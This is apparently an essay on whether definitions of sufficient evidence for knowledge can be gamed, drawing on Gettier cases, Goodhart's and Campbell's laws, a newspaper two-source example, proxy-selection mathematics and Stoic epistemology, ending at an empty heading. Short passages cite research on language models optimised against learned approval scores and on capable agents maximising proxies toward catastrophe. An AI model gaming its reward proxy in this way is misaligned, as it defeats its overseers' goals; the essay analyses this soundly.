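# Can Any Definition of Sufficient Evidence for Knowledge Be Proof Against Gaming?

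## Knowledge, evidence and criteria that can be gamed

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and how knowing something differs from merely believing it. Courts, newspapers, universities and scientific journals face a practical version of this problem when they decide whether the evidence for a claim is good enough to treat the claim as known. They cannot argue every case from first principles, so they adopt rules, such as a minimum number of witnesses or a pass mark in an exam. People who want their claims accepted then have a reason to satisfy the rule whether or not they have the knowledge it is meant to detect. Some argue that this is unavoidable because any rule definite enough to apply can also be exploited.

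### What knowledge requires

The usual and clearest starting point is the account of knowledge as justified true belief. On this account, a person knows that a claim is true if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls the account's reputation as the "traditional" one something of a convenient fiction, since it was mostly its twentieth-century critics who spelled it out.

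The truth condition requires a claim to be true before anyone can know it, so nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. A claim can be true even if nobody can show that it is, as when a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks. The belief condition requires a settled belief, which is firmer than thinking the claim fairly likely.

The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In the encyclopedia's example, William flips a coin and is convinced for no reason that it will land tails. His belief turns out to be true, but he did not know it. The point goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates considers a lawyer who talks a jury into a belief that happens to be true. The jury's case is more relevant to gaming, because the lawyer produced the belief by a method that would have worked just as well if the claim had been false.

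Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence. Reliabilists hold that it is justified when the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Most of these philosophers agree that having good evidence is not enough if the belief rests on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes this only because a black cat crossed the street. A definition of sufficient evidence therefore has to mention the basis of the belief. Evidence is knowledge-sufficient if someone who believes a true claim on the basis of it thereby knows the claim.

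The word "true" in that definition matters because of fallibilism, the view that a person can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it. Two travellers look up different trains in the same printed timetable, and one of the trains has been rescheduled that morning. Their evidence is equally good, but a fallibilist will say that only the traveller whose train has not been rescheduled knows when it leaves. Neither could have noticed the difference from the timetable, so sufficient evidence can still mislead. A justified belief can also fall short of knowledge by being true only by luck, as in a Gettier case. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) collects several statements of fallibilism, including Stewart Cohen's 1988 remark that its acceptance is "virtually universal", along with Jessica Brown's more recent finding that support for it is fading. The paper goes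 further than most fallibilists and proposes dropping the truth condition, so that a well-supported falsehood could count as knowledge. That is a minority position. For an editor or a judge, it would also address a different question, since they want to avoid accepting falsehoods and not merely to be blameless when they do.

### Definitions and criteria

A definition of knowledge states what knowledge is, while a criterion is a stated condition that people use to decide who has it. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that a definition can be correct without giving an inquirer anything more to check. Suppose someone has inquired carefully into whether P, has come to believe it on good evidence, and then learns of an improved philosophical analysis of knowledge. Kaplan thought she would have nothing left to find out by applying the analysis. If it adds, say, that the belief must not rest on a false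 premise, she will already think her belief meets that condition, or she would not have thought her evidence good.

Institutions also need operational criteria, which somebody can check without first settling whether the claim is true or known. For example, "The witness was in the room and gave the same account twice" is more or less operational, while "The witness knows what happened" is not. An operational criterion serves as a proxy for the target, which is what people care about (here, knowledge). Gaming means satisfying the criterion by aiming at the criterion itself, without having what it is meant to indicate.

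### The editor and the two sources

A newspaper editor prints a claim as known if two independent sources confirm it. Someone who wants a false story in the paper then arranges for two people to tell it to her reporter.

Most of the rule's value depends on the word "independent", which is also the hardest part for the editor to check. She can establish that two people said the same thing, that they have different employers, and that neither mentions the other. It is much harder to establish whether both got the story from a third person. The arranger has met the version of the rule that a newsroom can apply, something like "two people with no visible connection", but not the strict version, because two people reciting one script are not independent. The editor could insist on the strict version, but the more strictly she reads the rule, the harder it is for her to tell whether a story meets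 it.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a pass is worth. It is the number of times more often true claims pass a criterion than false ones do:

likelihood ratio = (probability that a true claim passes) ÷ (probability that a false claim passes)

The odds that a claim is true after it passes the check equal the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, passing is no evidence either way.

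To see how the two-source rule behaves, suppose that any one source will confirm 80% of the true claims a reporter brings and 10% of the false ones. A single source is then 8 times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one. Two sources are independent here if, given whether the claim is true, one source's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's. Two independent sources both confirm a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they are 64 times as likely to confirm a true claim. If half the claims that reach the editor are true, about 98.5% of what the editor prints will be true. If the second source merely repeats the first, the ratio falls back to 8 and the percentage to about 89%.

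If somebody arranges confirmation for one false claim in ten, and those claims always pass, the probability that a false claim passes rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The ratio falls to 0.64 ÷ 0.109, a little under 6. The editor's two sources are now weaker evidence than one source was before the interference, even though nobody has interfered with nine in ten false claims.

The ratio is a limited measure of success because it concerns only truth, and knowledge requires more than truth. If an arranged story happens to be true, the editor has printed something she does not know, but it still counts in her favour in the ratio.

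### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies under pressure came out of British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, worked with his colleague Andrew Crockett on how the amount of money people in Britain held varied with income and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending, because if the relationship held, the authorities could manage the quantity of money through interest rates. The consultative document announcing the new system appeared on 14 May 1971, according to Goodhart (2014) in *Competition and Credit Control*.

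In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation relating them broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. At times the rates on large deposits rose so high relative to lending rates that some borrowers could, arguably, make money by taking out a loan and depositing it again. This increases £M3 without anyone buying anything. M1 remained predictable. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that failed most clearly was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

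Goodhart turned this into a remark for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. As *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it, he said that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart has since described the remark as a jocular footnote, and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on it.

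The most commonly quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target. She was following Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The rewording makes the claim broader and less exact. Goodhart was writing about a regularity, a relation between two quantities, which can break while each quantity remains measurable. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies offers the thermostat as a counterexample to the popular version. A thermostat both measures and targets temperature, but this doesn't make temperature a bad measure of itself. Davies concludes that people who set targets should target what they care about,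 not an easier quantity they believe is related to it. That is sensible advice for a central bank, which can target inflation directly. It is hard for an editor to follow, because she has no instrument that measures whether a source knows what he is talking about.

Goodhart's own case is also a weaker example of gaming than its reputation suggests. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* shows that the Bank and the Treasury followed money-supply objectives from 1971 but did not publish them, so the banks could hardly have been aiming at them. According to Goodhart, the banks were pursuing market share under new rules, and the regularity failed as a side effect.

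The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave deliberate manipulation much more prominence. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed what he called pessimistic laws, now usually combined as Campbell's law. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's conference, so he has a fair claim to priority.

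Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes is directly relevant here. In Texarkana, schools hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When challenged, they replied that the contract defined the goal as higher scores on that one test, so they had done what they agreed to do. They were treating an operational criterion as though it were the definition, but it is hard to say what in the contract they had got wrong.

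### Three questions about a criterion

To ask whether a criterion for knowledge "can be gamed" is to ask at least three things at once.

One question is whether anybody can meet the criterion without having the knowledge. If sufficient evidence is fallible, people can plainly meet the editor's rule without knowledge even when nobody is cheating, because two honest bystanders can misread the same number plate.

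A criterion that people can meet by accident, without knowledge, is not always one they can meet on purpose. Nobody could have planned the bystanders' mistake, for example. Or suppose an examiner asks a candidate to write down the result of a coin toss before the toss. A candidate who knows nothing will pass half the time, so the test is a poor one, but cunning can't improve those odds as long as nobody can touch the coin. The two-source rule is much better at rejecting false claims from ordinary sources but much easier to game, because anyone who can recruit two plausible talkers can pass it almost at will.

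Even if a criterion can be gamed, people may not find it worthwhile. Recruiting two plausible talkers takes effort, and they may confess. Campbell's comparison of vote counts and census figures in Chicago shows how much the incentive to cheat can matter. The vote counts had elaborate safeguards, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. People in the region nevertheless trusted the census and suspected the votes, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Until shortly before he wrote, politicians had used the census so little that for decades they neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts by it, so hardly anyone had a reason to falsify it.

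## The argument that every usable criterion can be gamed

The editor could respond to an invented story by tightening her rule. She might ask for three sources, or for documents. A sceptic would tell her not to bother, because the trouble comes from relying on any rule that a newsroom can actually apply. The sceptic's argument has four premises, in which a "usable" criterion is an operational one:

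1. A usable criterion checks something other than knowledge.
2. People can have what the criterion checks without having the knowledge.
3. A reward for passing gives people who lack the knowledge a reason to produce what the criterion checks.
4. Anyone who repairs the criterion ends up with another usable criterion, and the same three claims apply to it.

The sceptic concludes that people can game every usable criterion, and that no series of repairs will produce an exception.

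The argument has no clear founder, and its premises come from different literatures. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, come closest to stating it in full, although they are writing about goal-directed systems in general, not knowledge. They propose that a system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it, that this creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge, and that they do diverge unless something in the system counterbalances or constrains the pressure. That last condition makes their conclusion weaker than the sceptic's.

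### How well the premises hold up

A usable criterion almost by definition checks something other than knowledge, but it doesn't follow that someone can meet the criterion without having knowledge. A carpenter can check that a triangular frame has three equal angles by measuring its sides, because geometry guarantees that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. The sceptic therefore needs a separate reason to think that no similar guarantee connects evidence with knowledge.

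Fallibilism supplies one reason to think that every usable criterion can be gamed, since it allows people to have good evidence for falsehoods. Philosophers who accept only truth-guaranteeing evidence reject this premise. *Epistemic Fallibilism* argues that philosophers set themselves an insoluble problem if they require knowledge to be true and also expect the rest of their definition to assure truth. Linda Zagzebski's recipe for constructing Gettier cases exploits the gap between good evidence and truth. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds a practical reason, which is that institutions have to build their proxies with limited time and money. A journal must accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate, and an exam can contain only so many questions.

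Braganza argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. This seems right, but people can have a reason to cheat without being able to, as the coin-toss exam shows. So the argument that every usable criterion can be gamed also requires that at least some people who lack the knowledge can produce what the criterion checks. For tests of forecasters, mathematicians have proved theorems about when this is possible.

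A well-known case from colonial Hanoi, retold by John and colleagues, illustrates the premise about repairs. In 1902 French officials who feared plague offered a reward for every dead rat. The number of corpses grew exponentially, while the rats underground seemed unaffected. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the scheme to the general public. People soon noticed rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the scheme ended, they released the animals, and the rat population surged.

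Hanoi shows that a second criterion can be as easy to game as the first. But it is a poor guide to repairs in general, because the officials changed the rule to get rid of a smell, not to stop cheating, and a tail is weaker evidence than a carcass that a rat is dead. The biologist Harris (2024), commenting on John and colleagues, argues that whether such a "proxy treadmill" appears in an evolutionary model depends on what the model assumes about Goodhart's law, which leaves room for signals that stay reliable.

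### Four ways a proxy loses its link to the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. All four can weaken the two-source rule, but only one requires someone outside the newsroom to exploit the rule.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a proxy consists of the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Suppose the editor scores stories by how convincing their two sources sound. Each score combines the quality of the evidence with luck, such as a source's confident manner. If evidence and luck are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, a story that scores 4 will on average have evidence worth only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The harm is limited,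 though, because the editor still does better by choosing high-scoring stories than by choosing at random, and she can discount the scores if she knows how noisy they are.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes people into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design tolerance. The editor may have learned to trust two sources on road accidents and council meetings, which witnesses see for themselves. If she then applies the rule to a secret military operation, everyone willing to talk may have heard about it at the same briefing. The rule can fail this way even if nobody lies, and she could not predict the failure from how well the rule worked for road accidents.

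**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the person relying on the proxy breaks the link by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' scores on two different tests then probably agree less well than before. In the newsroom, the editor might tell her reporters to get a second source for every story. A reporter then rings somebody, repeats what the first source said, and asks whether that sounds right. More stories now have two sources, but the second source's answer depends on what the first one said.

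**Adversarial Goodhart** involves other people with goals of their own. Sometimes they exploit a selection that would happen anyway. A publicist with fifty rumours about a rival can find the ones that two unconnected people already believe and pass only those to a newspaper. Both sources will be sincere. In other cases the incentive creates the behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story (possibly a legend) about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A newspaper that pays for confirmations can likewise expect people to supply them.

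*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The first objection matters here because noise and unfamiliar conditions show that someone can have evidence without knowledge even when nobody is gaming the criterion. Of the newsroom examples, only the publicist, the paid confirmers and perhaps the reporter with a shortcut are aiming at the criterion itself.

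### What forgery does to a pass

The damage from gaming can be calculated. Suppose 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones pass a criterion, and an institution receives 1,000 claims, half of them true. Then 450 true claims and 50 false ones pass, so a claim that has passed is 90% likely to be true.

If forgers raise the pass rate of false claims to 60%, 300 false claims pass alongside the same 450 true ones, and a claim that passes has only a 60% chance of being true. The forgers can also submit another 1,500 false claims, so that only 20% of all claims are true. If the pass rate for false claims stays at 60%, 1,200 of them pass alongside the 450 true ones, and the chance that a passing claim is true falls to about 27%.

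| | Share of claims that are true | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passed claim is true | Chance that a failed claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forgery | 50% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Forgery | 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Forgery and flooding | 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |

Forgery weakens the criterion by lowering the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.5. Flooding leaves the ratio unchanged but adds bad submissions to the pool, so each submission starts from lower odds before it is tested. An institution can sometimes deal with flooding without changing its criterion, for example by charging a fee for each submission or by accepting submissions only from people it has dealt with before.

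Even in the worst row, a pass raises the chance that a claim is true from 20% to 27%, so it still carries some information. It would carry none if false claims passed as often as true ones. If forged claims always pass and other false claims pass 10% of the time, that would require forged evidence for eight out of every nine false claims. With any more forgery than that, a pass would become evidence against a claim.

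An institution that knows about the forgery is also better off than one that doesn't, since it can treat a pass as meaning 60% rather than 90%. *All I know is Goodhart* argues more generally that merely expecting a proxy to fail under pressure greatly reduces the harm. Commenters on the post doubted that one piece of information could help that much, and one objected that we often know the target only through the measurement. The editor has this problem, because she needs to know roughly how common forgery is to correct for it, and her records don't identify successful forgeries as forgeries.

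### Why rare, large errors matter

The two-source rule gives only a pass or a fail. Many criteria give a score instead, and people keep the highest scorers. An editor might count confirmations and print the stories that have the most. Whether stricter selection helps depends on the kind of errors the score contains.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

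M = G + ξ

In most of their cases, the error is independent of the goal. They keep only the claims scoring in the top fraction α and work out what happens to the goal as α shrinks. They also track the correlation between goal and measure among the remaining claims. Their main finding is that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, that is, how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

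Large errors become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution. An error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times less likely than one of more than two, and an error of more than eight is about 50 billion times less likely than one of more than four. Under a power law, doubling the size threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by the same number, say eight, however large the threshold already is. Power laws are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential.

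If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected claims drifts very slowly towards zero. But if the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the average goal rises at first, then falls as selection gets stricter, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. This happens in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's illustration even though the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so that the measure and the goal correlate at more than 0.9999 across the whole pool.

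If a score is higher than the goal alone could produce, a large error must have made up the difference. A bad claim needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same threshold. Under a power law, an error that must exceed a given size tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that size, so bad claims that pass the threshold tend to pass it by more. Among the top scorers, a higher score is then a sign of a worse claim. Something similar happens with confirmations. Few private events have more than a handful of independent witnesses, so if forty people ring the newsroom with the same account of one, an organised campaign is the likelier explanation.

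El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over the whole pool, selecting a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping no fewer than about the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. These numbers are startling, but they don't hold for every kind of goal. When the goal follows a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's, one of their own examples shows harm only at a selection of about one in four million, where the formula would have suggested one in 256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top.

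Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar results for language models trained against a learned score of human approval. They proved that if the score's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores ends up serving the goal no better than not selecting. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal rises without limit as the scores do. The scores they sampled from existing models looked mostly light-tailed, so the first outcome is not inevitable.

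Independence between the goal and the error is a convenient assumption, but it is often false. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dropping it makes little difference for normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error. The correlation still fades and the goal still rises, a combination they call benign. They then construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. In this case, strict selection drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The danger therefore depends on which claims get the large errors as well as on the error's tail.

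Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their settings contain no adversary. Their theorems describe selection among claims that already exist, which limits what the sceptic can take from them. But the theorems help to explain why a forger makes matters worse. People with true stories have little need to manufacture support for them, so forgery adds its largest errors to false stories.

### Whether gaming makes a criterion worthless

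The sceptic's premises, with the added claim about ability, support the conclusion that every usable criterion can be gamed to some extent. It doesn't follow that criteria are worthless, though people often draw that conclusion. *Building less-flawed metrics* documents many failures of metrics but also credits them with improvements in business, medicine, education and academia.

Maximising a proxy can make things better or worse, depending on the circumstances. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several goods compete for limited resources and the proxy measures only some of them. Maximising the proxy then drives every unmeasured good to its minimum. Neth shows that this can still be an improvement, using an example in which the total value of two goods is x + y and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone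 leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each good, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

Neth uses happiness and beauty as the example goods, but they could equally be the number of sources in a story and the care with which a reporter questions them. Judging stories only by their number of sources would harm a newsroom that already questions sources carefully, though it might help a careless one. In general, Neth argues, optimizing a proxy does harm when the unmeasured things matter enough, and start in a good enough state, that losing them would outweigh any gain on the proxy.

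The model also assumes that people optimise the proxy as far as they can. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable artificial agent that maximises a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that for an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities, there is a proxy that improves on existing performance. In the simulations that Braganza (2019) describes in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, corruption stays limited under constant pressure and settles at a fairly stable level. That level depends on how much information the proxy carries about the goal and on how much the competitors care about doing the job well. If the proxy is good enough in this model, even people who aim only at the proxy still serve the goal.

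The premise about repairs is also weaker than it sounds, because each repair can be worth making even if none is final. In the earlier example, forgery left a passing claim with a 60% chance of being true. To do this, forgers have to fake the evidence for five out of nine false claims, assuming their fakes always pass. If the institution then adds a check that catches half the fakes and stops no true claims, the repaired criterion is still a proxy, but a claim that passes now has about a 74% chance of being true.

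Finding good repairs is harder than this example suggests. Neth considers changing the proxy whenever it begins to fail, but notes that doing this perfectly would require measuring everything that matters, which would make the proxy unnecessary. Using several proxies at once helps, though they may all omit the same thing. More modestly, he suggests that people stop optimizing for a proxy once things start getting worse, which requires someone to notice when that happens.

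The sceptic can fairly reply that the question was whether a criterion can identify evidence good enough for knowledge, and a criterion can fail at that long before it becomes worthless. An editor doesn't know that a story is true just because it has a 60% chance of being true. If a pass means a 60% or 74% chance of truth, it still helps the editor decide which stories to investigate further, but it is no longer enough for knowledge.

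### Measuring the thing itself

Davies objects to the first premise. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he argues that Goodhart's law concerns proxies for the internal states of complex systems, which nobody can observe directly. He thinks temperature is a safe target for a thermostat, and the number of smallpox infections is a safe target for anyone trying to eliminate the disease. He would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want".

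Davies is right that these targets survive because they measure what people care about, but they don't prevent cheating. An official whose bonus depends on smallpox figures can leave cases out of the report, since the ministry receives a count of reported infections. Davies accepts that choosing the right target doesn't guarantee success, and that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

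The larger difficulty is that knowledge can't be counted the way infections can. A doctor can diagnose smallpox by examining a patient, without relying on the official statistics. To count the stories her paper knows to be true, the editor would have to establish that each one is true, which is what her criterion was supposed to help her do. Sometimes she can do this later. If the paper reports that a minister will resign on Friday, anyone can check on Saturday whether it happened, and an editor who keeps track of such cases has a check on her sources that they can't easily fake. But many stories are never settled this way. Even when they are, she is counting the stories that were true, which may include some that nobody knew to be true, because a source who guessed right about the minister will look exactly like one who knew.

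## The proposal that only truth-guaranteeing evidence counts

The editor could adopt a stricter definition, on which evidence is sufficient only if nobody could have it for a false claim. A source who guessed that the minister would resign never had such evidence, because he could have guessed just as confidently about a minister who was staying. If sufficient evidence guarantees truth, the sceptic is wrong that people can always have it without having knowledge. The proposal is old, and most of its modern defenders adopted it because of Gettier cases, not forgers.

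### Zagzebski's recipe

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells one. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and well supported, but almost all epistemologists agree that it isn't knowledge.

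People had noticed such cases long before Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to it and happen to find real water under a rock. After Gettier, philosophers tried to exclude these cases by adding a condition to the definition. One obvious condition was that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This deals with Smith, who reasoned from the false claim that Jones would get the job. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that seems to involve no inference. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, while a real dog sits nearby, hidden from him.

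Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that no such addition could work as long as the conditions other than truth leave even a small chance that the belief is false. She gave a general procedure for producing counterexamples:

1. Take a belief that meets every condition in the definition except truth. It is justified strongly enough for knowledge, but through bad luck it is false.
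2. Change the story so that the belief is true after all, through a piece of good luck that has nothing to do with the person's reasons for holding it.

If the other conditions don't guarantee truth, a case like the one in step 1 must be possible. The error has to be a matter of luck, because a philosopher who could describe its cause could add the absence of that cause to the definition. Doing this for every possible error would produce conditions that guarantee truth. Step 2 doesn't change the person's justification. The belief now meets the whole definition, but the person is no closer to knowing than before.

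Zagzebski aimed her own example at Alvin Plantinga, who held that a true belief is knowledge when it comes from faculties working properly in a suitable environment. Mary has good but imperfect eyesight, and has often recognised her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. This time the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks very like him and who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. She mistakenly believes her husband is in the living room, though nobody is trying to fool her and her eyes are working as well as usual. If her husband is also in the room, sitting where she can't see him, her belief is true but isn't knowledge.

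Plantinga could reply that Mary was a little hasty, but she was no hastier than on all the evenings when she was right and we would have said she knew. A standard strict enough to exclude her mistake would also exclude many ordinary beliefs that we count as knowledge.

### Facts that would change the person's mind

A more ambitious repair adds a defeasibility condition, under which a person lacks knowledge if there is a fact that would remove their justification if they learned it, even if they never do. Smith, for example, would have lost his reason for the belief about the coins if he had learned that Jones would not get the job. George Pappas and Marshall Swain's version requires evidence so complete that no addition to it would remove the justification.

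Zagzebski pointed out that a false belief can never meet such a strong condition, because the fact that the belief is false would always undermine it. So the strong version blocks her recipe, but only because it guarantees truth.

A weaker version might count only facts that the person could reasonably have come across. Zagzebski replies with a medical case. Dr Jones believes that her patient has virus X. He has all the symptoms, no other known virus causes them, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against X. All her evidence is true, and nothing accessible to her counts significantly against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, because this patient's body happens to keep them at high levels for unusually long. Her belief is false, though it meets any reasonable version of the condition. Now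 suppose that the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to cause symptoms or affect the blood test. Dr Jones's belief is now true, but for reasons unrelated to her evidence.

A weaker version would also have to specify how much of a person's surroundings the evidence must take into account, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have not agreed on this. The strong version doesn't have this problem, but under it the editor could print only stories that no fact anywhere could overturn, and she has no way to check which stories those are.

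### Luck and intent

A Gettier case requires luck and a true belief, but nobody has to have planned it. Gaming requires intent, as when a forger sets out to produce good evidence for a claim that is usually false. In effect, the forger carries out the first step of Zagzebski's recipe and does not need the second.

The two can occur together. In a well-known example, which Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns. In Zagzebski's telling, the inhabitants have put up three barn fronts for every real barn to look more prosperous. The driver can't tell the difference from the road. He happens to look at a real barn and thinks, correctly, that it is a fine barn. Most philosophers deny that he knows this, though Ernest Sosa accepts that he does. If the majority are right, the inhabitants' deception has kept him from knowing it, even though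 nobody faked the barn he saw. An editor in a city full of forgers might likewise fail to know that a story is true, even if it is true and its sources are honest.

Someone can also create the good luck on purpose. In *Manifest Failure*, Turri imagines that Sherlock Holmes has worked out that a Dr Hubble poisoned the victim. Watson is still examining the scene, and Holmes sees that misleading clues will lead any competent investigator to conclude that the murderer has a limp. Holmes doesn't want Watson to be discouraged, so he slips out and kicks Hubble so hard that Hubble limps for the rest of his life. Watson then announces that the murderer has a limp, which is now true. His conclusion is even true because he worked so competently, since his competence is why Holmes decided to help. But Watson doesn't know that the murderer has a limp, because from his side it is pure luck that somebody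 changed the facts to fit his conclusion.

Despite these differences, both problems depend on the possibility that a false claim can meet the criterion. If nobody could have sufficient evidence for a false claim, Zagzebski's first step would be impossible, and so would the forger's task. False claims would never pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be infinite, and flooding could not change that.

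### The Stoics and the Academics

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens, defended a version of this proposal more than two thousand years before Gettier. Zeno thought that to form a belief is to assent to an impression, meaning a way things appear. He held that some impressions, which he called cognitive, warrant themselves, and that a wise person assents only to those.

In *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth*, Shogry translates and explains the three clauses of the Stoics' standard definition of a cognitive impression. First, the impression comes from what is the case. Second, it is "molded and stamped" by what is the case, which rules out impressions that are true by coincidence. In Shogry's example, a student reads the Saturday timetable on a Friday and plans to catch the 12:15. The Friday train is due at 11:45 but runs half an hour late, so he is right that he will catch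 his train if he arrives at 12:10. Third, the impression is of a kind that could not have come from what is not the case. There is evidence that the Stoics added this clause in reply to Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE and turned it towards scepticism.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005), Arcesilaus was willing to grant that many impressions are true and have the right causes. He denied that any impression meets the last clause, because for every true impression there could be a false one exactly like it. His detailed arguments are lost, but later sources suggest that he used two kinds of example. Some involved objects that nobody can tell apart, such as twins, eggs, or the marks of one seal in different pieces of wax. Others involved dreams, illusions and madness, in which false impressions seem just like true ones. If no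 impression meets the last clause, there are no cognitive impressions. The Stoics also held that it is irrational to assent to any other kind, so Arcesilaus argued that by their own standards they should assent to nothing.

How damaging this is depends on what makes an impression cognitive. Many scholars think it is a special clarity and detail that the person can notice. The Stoics then have to deny that a dream or hallucination could ever be as clear, which is a bold claim. Shogry defends the other main reading, on which the impression's causal history makes it cognitive. An impression with the right causal connection to this egg could not have come from a different egg, however alike the two look. On this reading, Arcesilaus's examples leave room for truth-guaranteeing evidence and suggest only that people can't tell from the impression itself whether they have it.

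Critics of the causal reading object that it would make cognitive impressions useless as a criterion. Shogry answers that the Stoics expected a person to become an expert in the circumstances that produce them. Everybody knows not to trust their eyes in the dark. It is harder to notice that one is temporarily deranged, or that one lacks the training to identify what one is looking at, but the ideal Stoic considers even these things before assenting. This is a good answer for the ideal Stoic, but other people have to judge the circumstances by signs that someone else can fake. A waxwork at Madame Tussauds can fool visitors who know how to recognise a face in good light.

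### Does warrant entail truth?

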